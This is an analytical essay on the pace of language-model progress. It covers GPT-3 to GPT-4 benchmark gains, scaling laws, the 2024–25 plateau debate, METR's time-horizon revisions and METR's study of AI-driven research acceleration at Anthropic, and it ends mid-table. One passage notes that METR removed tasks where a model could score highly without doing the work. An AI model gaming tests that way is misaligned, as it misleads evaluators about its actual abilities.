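People who compared the answers preferred the full-size InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and still preferred it 71% of the time when the researchers put examples in GPT-3's prompt. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Yet the training did not improve scores on several standard benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation. Its basic form slightly lowered them until the researchers mixed some ordinary text prediction back in.

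OpenAI ran a similar comparison for GPT-4, in which people preferred its answers to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of 5,214 prompts. An 85% win rate corresponds to an Elo lead of about 300 points, and a 70.2% win rate to about 150. The two experiments used different prompts and judges, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that teaching GPT-3 to follow instructions made at least as much difference to users as the later change from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

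GPT-3.5 reached the public with ChatGPT in November 2022, less than four months before GPT-4. OpenAI tested both models on the same benchmarks, and GPT-3's results are available for six of them.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Share of the total gain already reached by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (school and professional questions) | 43.9% | 70.0% | 86.4% | 61% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 0% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 72% |
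| ARC (grade-school science) | 51.6% | 85.2% | 96.3% | 75% |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic; partial credit) | 36.5 | 64.1 | 80.9 | 62% |
| HellaSwag (everyday common sense) | 79.3% | 85.5% | 95.3% | 39% |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 77.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% | 40% |

The prompts did not always contain the same number of worked examples, so small differences mean little. On four of the six benchmarks, though, GPT-3.5 had already achieved well over half of the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4. GPT-4 still improved substantially on GPT-3.5. The error rate on MMLU roughly halved at each step, from 56% for GPT-3 to 30% for GPT-3.5 and 14% for GPT-4.

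Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced a model called Chinchilla in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). It scored 67.6% on MMLU in March 2022. A straight line from GPT-3 through Chinchilla reaches about 80% by GPT-4's release, or about 78% if the line is straight in log-odds instead of percentage points. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, six to eight points above those projections. That is a real lead, though a line through two models is weak evidence of a trend.

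GPT-4's lead over the best earlier systems varied widely. It was 11 points on MMLU and about 10 on HellaSwag and ARC. On HumanEval, a system built around GPT-3.5 had already reached 65.8%, compared with GPT-4's 67.0%, and on DROP a specialised system was still ahead by 7.5 points. GPT-4's generality was a larger advance than most of its gains on individual benchmarks, because many of the competing systems had extra training or special engineering for a single benchmark, while GPT-4 was one general model that did well on nearly all of them.

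### The trend test

METR's time horizon allows a more direct test, because it covers GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 on one scale. Epoch AI reports that the 50% time horizon rose 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The first rise was larger but took longer, so the two should be compared by doubling time. A 36-fold rise is log₂(36), or about 5.2, doublings. GPT-4 came 33.5 months after GPT-3, which gives about 6.5 months per doubling.

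| Step | Months | Rise in time horizon | Doubling time | Rise expected if the horizon doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 33.5 | 36-fold | 6.5 months | 28-fold |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 29 | 25-fold | 6.2 months | 18-fold |

The last column uses METR's original estimate of the long-run trend. GPT-4's horizon was about 1.3 times the trend's prediction, so it arrived less than three months earlier than expected. The doubling time after GPT-4 was slightly shorter than the one before, whereas it would have been much longer if GPT-4 had been a jump followed by refinement.

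The test has weaknesses. METR fitted its trend to data that included GPT-3 and GPT-4, so the step between them was bound to match the trend to some extent. GPT-3 failed all of METR's longer tasks, so its place on the chart depends entirely on the very short ones. The doublings may also have differed in difficulty. If tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models, as Nguyen and Fithian found, then nearly three of the 4.6 doublings between GPT-4 and GPT-5 were unusually easy, and the earlier step was the greater achievement. But the later step was larger on the early version of Epoch AI's index that Lewis used. Comparing only the endpoints also hides changes in pace between them, and Epoch AI finds that progress sped up during 2024, about midway between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

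Epoch AI also compared benchmark scores and found dramatic gains both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5. This evidence is weaker, for reasons that Epoch AI mostly acknowledges. To capture progress as people perceived it, Epoch AI chose benchmarks that were widely cited at the time and on which the earlier model had struggled. This left the later model a lot of room to improve, and it meant that the two steps were measured on different tests. Epoch AI also counted plain percentage points, although going from 90% to 95% is arguably harder than going from 50% to 55%. For three of the benchmarks it had no results for the original GPT-4 and used later versions, which probably understates the gain to GPT-5. Epoch AI calls the exercise difficult and subjective.

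### Could anyone have predicted GPT-4?

OpenAI predicted part of GPT-4's performance before it had finished training the model. It first trained much smaller models in the same way, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and measured their log loss on a body of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data. It then fitted a scaling law,

L(C) = aC^b + c,

where C is training compute and L is log loss. The constant c is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. The exponent b is negative, so the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. To take an invented example, suppose that each tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of this avoidable loss. After four such increases, 0.8⁴ or 41% of it is left, and a developer can work this out before paying for the large model. OpenAI made its prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, and the final loss matched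 it closely.

It is harder to predict whether a model can do a particular job, because small models may fail at it almost every time. OpenAI's solution for HumanEval was to let the smaller models try each problem many times and to work with the logarithm of the success rate. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and one that succeeds once in 100 would both look useless in a single try, but the logarithm registers the tenfold difference. OpenAI found that

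−(average of log pass rate) = α · C^(−k),

where α and k are positive constants. As compute grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and the pass rate approaches 100%. From models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI extrapolated the pass rate for groups of problems sorted by difficulty. The predictions were accurate for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, and the method works only where the small models succeed at least occasionally.

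Some abilities remained hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking at the time, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse on it as they grew larger, and GPT-4 reversed the pattern. OpenAI published no advance predictions for MMLU or the bar exam. Its successful forecasts predicted how well a model would perform with a given amount of compute, so an outsider in 2020 could not have used them to predict that someone would use that much compute by 2023.

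Outsiders also made forecasts. In 2020 Lukas Finnveden published *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, which used the results of GPT-3 and its seven smaller versions. For each type of benchmark, he rescaled the scores so that 0 stood for guessing and 1 for the best possible result. He plotted these scores against log loss and extended the trend once with straight lines and once with S-curves. He then used a scaling law to estimate the model size and data needed to reach each level of log loss. Finnveden warned that noisy data make it hard to predict where an S-curve will bend unless many points lie beyond the bend, and he had almost none. He guessed that the S-curves would underestimate performance more often than they overestimated it.

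Finnveden checked the trend against GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI had published results for only four of the more than 20 benchmarks he had used. GPT-4 beat the trend on ARC, matched it on HellaSwag, and fell short on WinoGrande and DROP. On average, it was on the trend. Finnveden thought this might be a little disappointing, because he would have expected better training methods since GPT-3 to put it slightly above.

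This supports the view that GPT-4 was predictable, but less strongly than it first appears. By 2023 Finnveden had added Google's model PaLM to the data and switched to the newer scaling law from the Chinchilla paper, so the lines were no longer exactly those of 2020. Models were also already close to the maximum score on several of the four benchmarks, which left little room for a surprise. Finnveden relied on Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's compute, which someone forecasting before the release would have had to guess. *GPT-4 Predictions*, which attempted such a forecast, starts from an estimate of compute, works out the best combination of model size and training data, and derives the expected log loss from those.

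People who forecast scores directly did much worse. A 2021 expert forecast put the best MMLU score in June 2023 at 63.4%. Chinchilla passed that score 15 months early, and GPT-4 exceeded it by 23 points. GPT-4 must have looked like a large jump to those experts, but their forecast had already proved too low with Chinchilla, well before GPT-4 came out.

### In what sense was it a jump?

Measured performance can improve steadily without people noticing a steady improvement. In a 2021 debate with the researcher Carl Shulman, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, said he would not be very surprised if benchmark results stayed on trend while GPT-4 seemed little smarter than GPT-3 in conversation. A commenter under the debate disagreed, expecting that if perplexity improved as much as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-3, apparent intelligence would improve at least as much as it had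 then. For the improvement to be smaller, the commenter argued, language would have to contain many easily learned patterns unrelated to meaning, and these would have to begin just where GPT-3 left off.

The commenter was closer to the truth, since GPT-4 stayed near the trend and also seemed much smarter. But GPT-4 was not a clean test of the argument, because part of what people noticed in conversation came from training models to follow instructions, which log loss does not measure.

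Many users felt that language models became useful with GPT-4. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* describes GPT-3.5 as a proof of concept with little other use, and lists companies that built GPT-4 into their products, including Duolingo, Khan Academy, Stripe and Morgan Stanley. That description understates how useful earlier models were, because a version of Codex was already powering GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code to programmers, in 2021. But GPT-4 was a real improvement for tasks that require a minimum level of reliability, such as tutoring or advising a bank's customers. The bar exam also sets a minimum standard, which GPT-4 met and GPT-3.5 did not.

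According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, GPT-4 also led its competitors on the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, while the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. A long lead can mean that one company leapt ahead or that few others could follow, so it is better evidence of OpenAI's position than of the field's pace.

For the field as a whole, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about as large as the existing trend would have produced in the 33.5 months between them. Compute grew at its usual rate, log loss followed a curve OpenAI had drawn in advance, and the time horizon was less than three months ahead of its trend. MMLU is the main exception, and even there GPT-4 was only six to eight points above a rough trend line. The step was a jump for people who had last tried a language model in 2020, and for people whose work needed more reliability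 than GPT-3.5 offered. Someone who had used Codex, InstructGPT and ChatGPT as they came out would have seen several smaller steps.

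## Did progress slow down or speed up after GPT-4?

Between early 2024 and late 2025, many observers concluded that language models had plateaued. Part of their evidence has held up, because pretraining at OpenAI barely improved for almost three years after GPT-4. But developers found other ways to make models better, and most measurements show faster progress since 2024 than before. By late 2026, observers were debating how much faster progress had become and whether gains on tests carry over to real work.

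### The case for a plateau

Marcus based his argument of April 2024 on a chart of MMLU scores, which rose steeply up to GPT-4 and then levelled off. In the thirteen months since GPT-4's release, several companies had built models about as good as GPT-4, but none had built a much better one. He took this as a sign that they were all running into the same limit.

In late 2024, news reports suggested that larger pretraining runs had begun to produce disappointing gains. The Information reported in November that Orion, a large new OpenAI model, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, warned users not to expect record benchmark scores. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4.5 solved 37% of the problems from a hard American school mathematics competition, compared with 9% for the earlier GPT-4o and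 87% for o3-mini, a cheaper reasoning model.

GPT-5 followed in August 2025, after more than two years of speculation, and many users found it only slightly better than the models they already had. In The New Yorker, the computer scientist Cal Newport raised the possibility that AI would not get much better. He wrote that companies had turned to post-training because pretraining no longer delivered large gains. He compared post-training to tuning a car, which makes it faster without turning it into a different car.

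One argument, made on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025, was that models had made little progress in reasoning about new kinds of question, and that their high scores on other tests came from practice on familiar kinds. The argument starts from ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. People can solve these puzzles, but the leading models scored close to zero when the test came out in March 2025.

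### What the scores and the release schedule hid

After GPT-4, MMLU scores could not rise by as much again. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, 42.5 points more than GPT-3, which left only 13.6 points to gain. By the logistic formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), another advance as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would have raised the score to about 98%. On Marcus's chart, that advance would have looked about a quarter as large as the first.

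ARC-AGI-2 had the opposite problem, because a model's score stays near zero, even as the model improves, until it can solve a few puzzles. In February 2026, less than a year after the test came out, Google reported that its Gemini 3 Deep Think model scored 84.6%.

Progress became harder to notice because OpenAI and its competitors released new models every few months, so people who kept up never saw the whole change at once. According to Globaia, which charts Epoch AI's data, the record on the ECI has passed from one company to another 12 times since GPT-4. The table shows the scores of some of the leading models.

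| Model | Company | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 122 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | September 2024 | 137 |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 143 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | March 2025 | 145 |
| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | November 2026 | 174 |

GPT-5 scored 28 points more than GPT-4 but only about three more than o3, which was less than four months old. That three-point gain is close to the normal pace for the period, and the difference from that pace is well within the margin of error. Someone who moved from o3 to GPT-5 had good reason to be unimpressed. The disappointed users had compared GPT-5 with the model just before it and expected a change as big as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which had taken almost three years.

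### Pretraining stalled and then recovered

Newport and the other sceptics had a better case about pretraining. In late 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the log loss of the company's models on data excluded from their training. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* (2026) puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, though it is almost three years newer. He concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models, apart from the larger GPT-4.5.

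These figures may be less comparable than they look. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, it changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and it may not have adjusted its chart for the change. It also admits that it had little unseen data to test on. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the flat stretch is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. According to Pachocki, a model with a log loss of about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking answers to open problems in mathematics. The drop in log loss from 0.91 to 0.76 is nearly twice the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. OpenAI attributes its faster pretraining progress in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation.

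Reasoning models are the main reason capability did not stall when pretraining did. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, two months before the reports about Orion. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score rose by 14 points a year from then on, while the best score among non-reasoning models rose by only 6, which is slow progress but not a plateau.

### How much faster has the index risen?

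In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the pace changed in April 2024. The best score achieved by any model up to a given date rose by about 8 points a year before then and about 15 points a year afterwards. The estimate for the earlier period is less certain because Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 to make the comparison, and it warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

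METR's time horizons show a smaller change at about the same time, with growth speeding up by 40% in October 2024. The agreement between the two measures is some evidence that progress sped up, but both rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Epoch AI says that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Lewis's suspicion that newer benchmarks exaggerate the change also applies to both measures.

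The record scores of late 2026 lie above the line Epoch AI drew. From GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2, the frontier rose 24 points in 15 months, or about 19 points a year, compared with about 12 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5. This calculation uses only three models, and a record-breaking model is more likely than most to have had a lucky score. A few more releases will show whether the pace has changed again.

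OpenAI's own figures suggest a smaller change. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the index. That is 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured for the whole industry since late 2024.

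### METR's revised time horizons

In January 2026 METR published Time Horizon 1.1, a revision of its measurements. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because the instructions were confusing or because a model could get a high score without doing the work. These changes raised the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests from its own software to Inspect, a system developed by the UK's AI Security Institute, and remeasured 14 of the 33 original models.

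| Models included in the trend | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The first row is a weak test of the change of tasks, because METR kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. In both columns, later starting dates give shorter doubling times, which supports the claim that progress sped up.

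The size of the speed-up depends on the tasks used to measure it. When METR switched to a new task suite, its time horizon estimate for the original GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, so the measured growth between the same two models was steeper. METR thinks the new suite is better, and says its mix of difficulty probably differs slightly from the old one's.

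With this revision, the estimated rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 61-fold instead of 25-fold, which cuts the doubling time from 6.2 months to 4.9. If GPT-3's old estimate stands, the rise from GPT-3 to GPT-4 shrinks from 36-fold to about 23-fold. GPT-4 would then be slightly behind METR's long-run trend instead of slightly ahead of it, which would make it look even less like a jump.

By early 2026 the best models were solving some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR could hardly measure the limits of their abilities. For Claude Opus 4.6, the uncertainty range was 5 to 66 hours. In April, Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months might be real or a statistical artefact.

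METR responded with longer and more varied tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. This falls between the 89 and 131 days in the table, but the tasks and models differ, so the comparison does not show whether growth sped up or slowed down during 2026.

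The models did much worse when the work called for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff did not consider a single one useful. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is easiest to use where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and much harder to use for a task such as choosing a research direction. A long time horizon in software therefore gives little indication of how well a model will do work that requires judgment. METR had no earlier scores on the same tasks, so these results don't show whether judgment is improving slowly.

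### METR's study of Anthropic

Public benchmarks cover only the models that companies release. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined data inside Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November.

METR received test results for unreleased models, figures on training compute and the efficiency of training methods, records of how much each team used AI, and internal surveys. It also interviewed about 15 staff members, but not about especially sensitive subjects. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. METR could still state its overall conclusions freely and say whether they depended on removed material.

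The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mowshowitz quotes METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The index has no true zero, but the ratio of two rates is still valid because it doesn't depend on the index's zero or unit. If the usual link between the index and time horizons holds, this speedup would cut the horizon's doubling time almost in half.

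More broadly, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

METR estimates that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On the simplest reading, if the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only 20% without AI. METR calls this share very uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. It is confident that training compute was not growing faster than before. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they used AI mostly as an assistant, and that work done entirely by AI contributed less.

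Some of the evidence for AI's share is weak. In informal polls on the company's Slack, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR gave these answers little weight because people had put little effort into them and because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company equally. If one stage of a project becomes 12 times as fast and the others don't, the slower stages still limit how soon the project is finished.

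Outsiders cannot check much of the rest. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR says that much of this material can be interpreted in several ways, that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which is a reason to want the full evidence but does not show that the company influenced the result.

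METR lists reasons why it might be wrong in either direction. The AECI covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in other work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a normal pace afterwards look like an acceleration. On the other hand, some growth rates seemed to have risen further just before the study ended. METR saw no obstacle that would stop progress in the following 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and is not confident in that conclusion.

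After METR's report appeared, the blogger nostalgebraist used the public scores to propose an alternative explanation in a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The comment observes that the industry's acceleration in 2024 was really an acceleration at OpenAI, which introduced reasoning models first and then held the lead. Anthropic's scores did not speed up that year but did in late 2025, by about the same factor of two. Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reasoning training later, in which case AI assistants would explain much less of the change than METR thinks.

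OpenAI's pace of 16.4 points a year fits this account fairly well. OpenAI's researchers also use AI heavily, so if AI assistance had doubled the pace at Anthropic, we might expect OpenAI to have sped up a good deal too. But OpenAI's pace could have fallen without AI assistance, and a company's internal index is not strictly comparable with Epoch AI's public one. METR also saw unpublished data that nostalgebraist did not, so the public figures do not refute METR's estimate.

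Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), written by an OpenAI employee, mentions another objection, that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing even faster than its models' capabilities. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano likewise find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute addresses only part of this objection, because a company also uses compute to run experiments and its AI assistants.

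### A faster trend or one step at Claude Mythos?

Anthropic's most striking advance was Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the first model in a family above its Opus models. METR estimated its time horizon at about 16 hours, and some commentators worried that it had become too capable for METR's test to measure. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026), replied that the 16-hour figure was for a 50% success rate, that all the tasks were software tasks, and that a test requiring 80% or 95% success would still leave plenty of room for improvement. He also noted that Mythos was close to the existing trend on the ECI, which covers more subjects. He thought much of the recent progress probably came from tools attached to the model, such as programs that run and check its code, and less from larger models.

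The scores of Anthropic's public models alone can be read in two ways. They may have started to rise faster in late 2025, or they may have jumped once at Mythos and otherwise risen at the old pace. A larger model could produce such a jump without speeding up later progress. Mowshowitz always doubted the second reading but considers it reasonable given the public data. He thinks the unreleased models in METR's study rule it out. Including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure Anthropic had published with its model Haiku 5.5, to 1.9.

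*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that combining the two readings, with a jump at Mythos followed by a steeper line, fits the scores quite well. The line after Mythos is about 1.63 times as steep as the one before. If the faster pace starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos, to allow time for the model to affect research, the figure is 1.69.

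The acceleration remains even without Mythos. The recent Opus models gain almost 35 points a year on Anthropic's index, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. At those rates the two lines would soon cross, so at least one of the rates cannot last. The Opus models may be catching up because Anthropic can use the larger model to help train them. As dprkay admits, the error bars are wide enough that all of these patterns could be noise around a single straight line or a smooth curve. The public scores are strongest as evidence against a slowdown, since none of the redrawn charts shows one.

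### Does real work show the same pace?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), the writer Ramez Naam questions whether any of these charts describe real work. He compares them with figures from OpenAI and Google on tasks that the companies' researchers gave to AI agents, which are models that carry out work in many steps. He calculates that the agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The 16-minute figure includes an increase he made to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools.

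A forecast based on the benchmarks would have greatly overestimated time horizons. Researchers have noticed that the 80% time horizon tends to roughly double with every five extra points on the ECI. Naam finds that this rule predicts horizons 33 times as long as the real one at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. *AI 2027*, a well-known 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, overestimated the real horizons more than 100-fold.

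Part of this gap exists because METR timed people who were slower than experts on the project. Naam says experts can be ten times faster, but dividing his gaps by ten still leaves a factor of three or four, probably because real work is messier than benchmark tasks. Benchmark designers choose tasks that a program can score, while a researcher's request may depend on unwritten knowledge or turn out to be impossible.

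Naam's second claim matters more for pace. He says OpenAI's 80% horizon grew dramatically more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, so the gap is widening. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for two ranges of task length, and METR's formula converts these rates into approximate horizons. The calculation below treats the ranges as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their midpoints on a logarithmic scale.

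| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is slower than METR's 3.6 months but still rapid exponential growth. The 80% horizon grew by only about a quarter. The 80% figures are less certain because they lie far below the length of the shortest tasks in the calculation. Still, they suggest that Naam is right about reliable work but that his conclusion is too broad for work in general.

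The two horizons can grow at different rates because a task's difficulty depends only partly on its length. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. If agents learn to do long tasks of some kinds but still fail at short tasks of other kinds, the 50% horizon rises quickly while the 80% horizon hardly moves.

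OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, which could distort the trend. The success rate would rise if researchers learned what the agents are good at and chose suitable tasks, and fall if they trusted the agents more and gave them harder ones. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks, but those tasks are tidier than real ones.

How much the difference matters depends on how serious a failure is. A programmer who can test the agent's work in a minute and discard failures benefits from the rising 50% horizon, but a manager who needs results nobody has to check gained much less between March and October 2026.

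## What makes capability jump, and what makes it level off?

Every known way of improving a language model yields smaller gains the more developers use it. Progress slows when they keep using the same methods without spending much more on them, and it can jump when they find a new one.

### Why each tenfold increase in compute buys less

The scaling law OpenAI used to predict GPT-4's log loss, L(C) = aC^b + c, implies diminishing returns. Suppose again that each tenfold increase in compute (C) removes a fifth of the avoidable loss, aC^b. Then 10^b is 0.8, and b is about −0.097.

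| Training compute | Avoidable loss | Reduction from the row above | Extra compute it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | | |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 9 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 0.51 | 0.13 | 900 |
| 10,000 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 9,000 |

The last reduction is half as large as the first and takes 1,000 times as much extra compute.

A company that wants steady gains therefore has to increase its compute exponentially. If it starts with one unit and adds another every year, its avoidable loss falls by 6.5% in the first year but by only 1.8% in the fifth. If it quadruples its compute every year, the loss falls by about 13% every year. The compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, according to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026).

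Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* quotes Sam Altman's rule of thumb that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. The essay objects that nobody has shown that intelligence comes in quantities. But if the rule holds even approximately, exponential growth in resources produces linear progress, like that of the ECI. The rule also implies that cuts in compute are less damaging than they sound, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* applies this to a possible American slowdown. If compute normally quadruples every year, a company that loses half of it falls back by only six months.

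Diminishing returns don't by themselves imply a plateau. In November 2024, when the disappointing reports about Orion appeared, the economist Scott Sumner compared a language model to a student on the blog Econlib. A student who has absorbed ten good economics textbooks and then reads 100 more won't know even twice as much economics. The blogger Gwern replied that this had been true from the start, and that developers had measured the effect and used it to plan their models. The news about Orion mattered only if returns had become worse than the scaling law predicted. Gwern added that the earlier leaps between GPT generations had taken roughly 100 times as much compute, so a model with only ten times GPT-4's compute should be a modest improvement.

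A slowdown could also come from the spending side. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) attributes much of the recent pace to an overhang, a stock of resources that existed before anyone had a use for them in AI and that can be used up only once. When ChatGPT came out, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and huge amounts of text were in digital form. Companies could put all this to work quickly, and the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022.

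Genewein and colleagues put growth in computing power per dollar at about 1.5-fold a year and growth in spending at about 2.5-fold. At those rates, a tenfold increase in compute takes about 1.7 years. If spending stopped growing, it would take 5.7 years. Gains from compute would then continue, but at less than a third of the present pace.

### New sources of improvement

The transformer, the network design behind all the GPT models, dates from 2017. Earlier language models read a text one word at a time and squeezed what they had read into a memory of fixed size, so they had to discard details before it was clear which ones would matter. A transformer keeps the whole context window available and uses a step called attention to calculate, for each token, which earlier tokens are relevant to it. During training, it can also process all the tokens of a passage at once, which suits graphics chips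 and so made much larger training runs worthwhile. Its main limit is the computation that long texts require, because doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of token pairs to compare.

In 2022, DeepMind used its Chinchilla model to show that developers had been dividing their compute poorly between model size and training text. On a fixed compute budget, a larger model must be trained on less text, and an earlier scaling law had led developers to favour size. DeepMind's own Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla performed better with about the same compute, using 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens.

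Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens of text per parameter, while GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two. At Chinchilla's ratio, GPT-3's compute would train a model of about 51 billion parameters, less than a third of GPT-3's size, on one trillion tokens. Developers could make this correction only once. A company that then keeps the ratio needs ten times as much text whenever it multiplies its compute by 100.

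In the Econlib discussion, Gwern says it was plainly wrong to claim, as people often did between 2020 and 2022, that training text had already run out. Developers trained their models on a few million books, while Google Books holds the text of perhaps a few hundred million, and Common Crawl, the web archive that many of them relied on, contains nothing from Twitter. Companies can also license newspaper archives, pay graduates to write, and have models generate or filter text. These sources cost more than a free download, so developers are limited more by the rising price of text than by a fixed supply.

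Instruction training gave users easier access to abilities that GPT-3 mostly had already. People strongly preferred InstructGPT, although it did no better on several benchmarks. Once a model reliably does what its users ask, further instruction training adds little. The most visible effect of this training was a jump in use. In 2022, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern predicted that the big technology companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to offer such models directly to the public. A later note in the essay calls this the most important wrong prediction on the list. ChatGPT, which changed the companies' minds, was in Gwern's words "a somewhat improved InstructGPT" with a more convenient web interface.

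Reinforcement learning for reasoning raised capability itself, and the evidence is unusually clear because pretraining hardly changed over the same period. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compares pretraining loss with scores on the company's index, the AECI. The figures below are for OpenAI's models and come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), published by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

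| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

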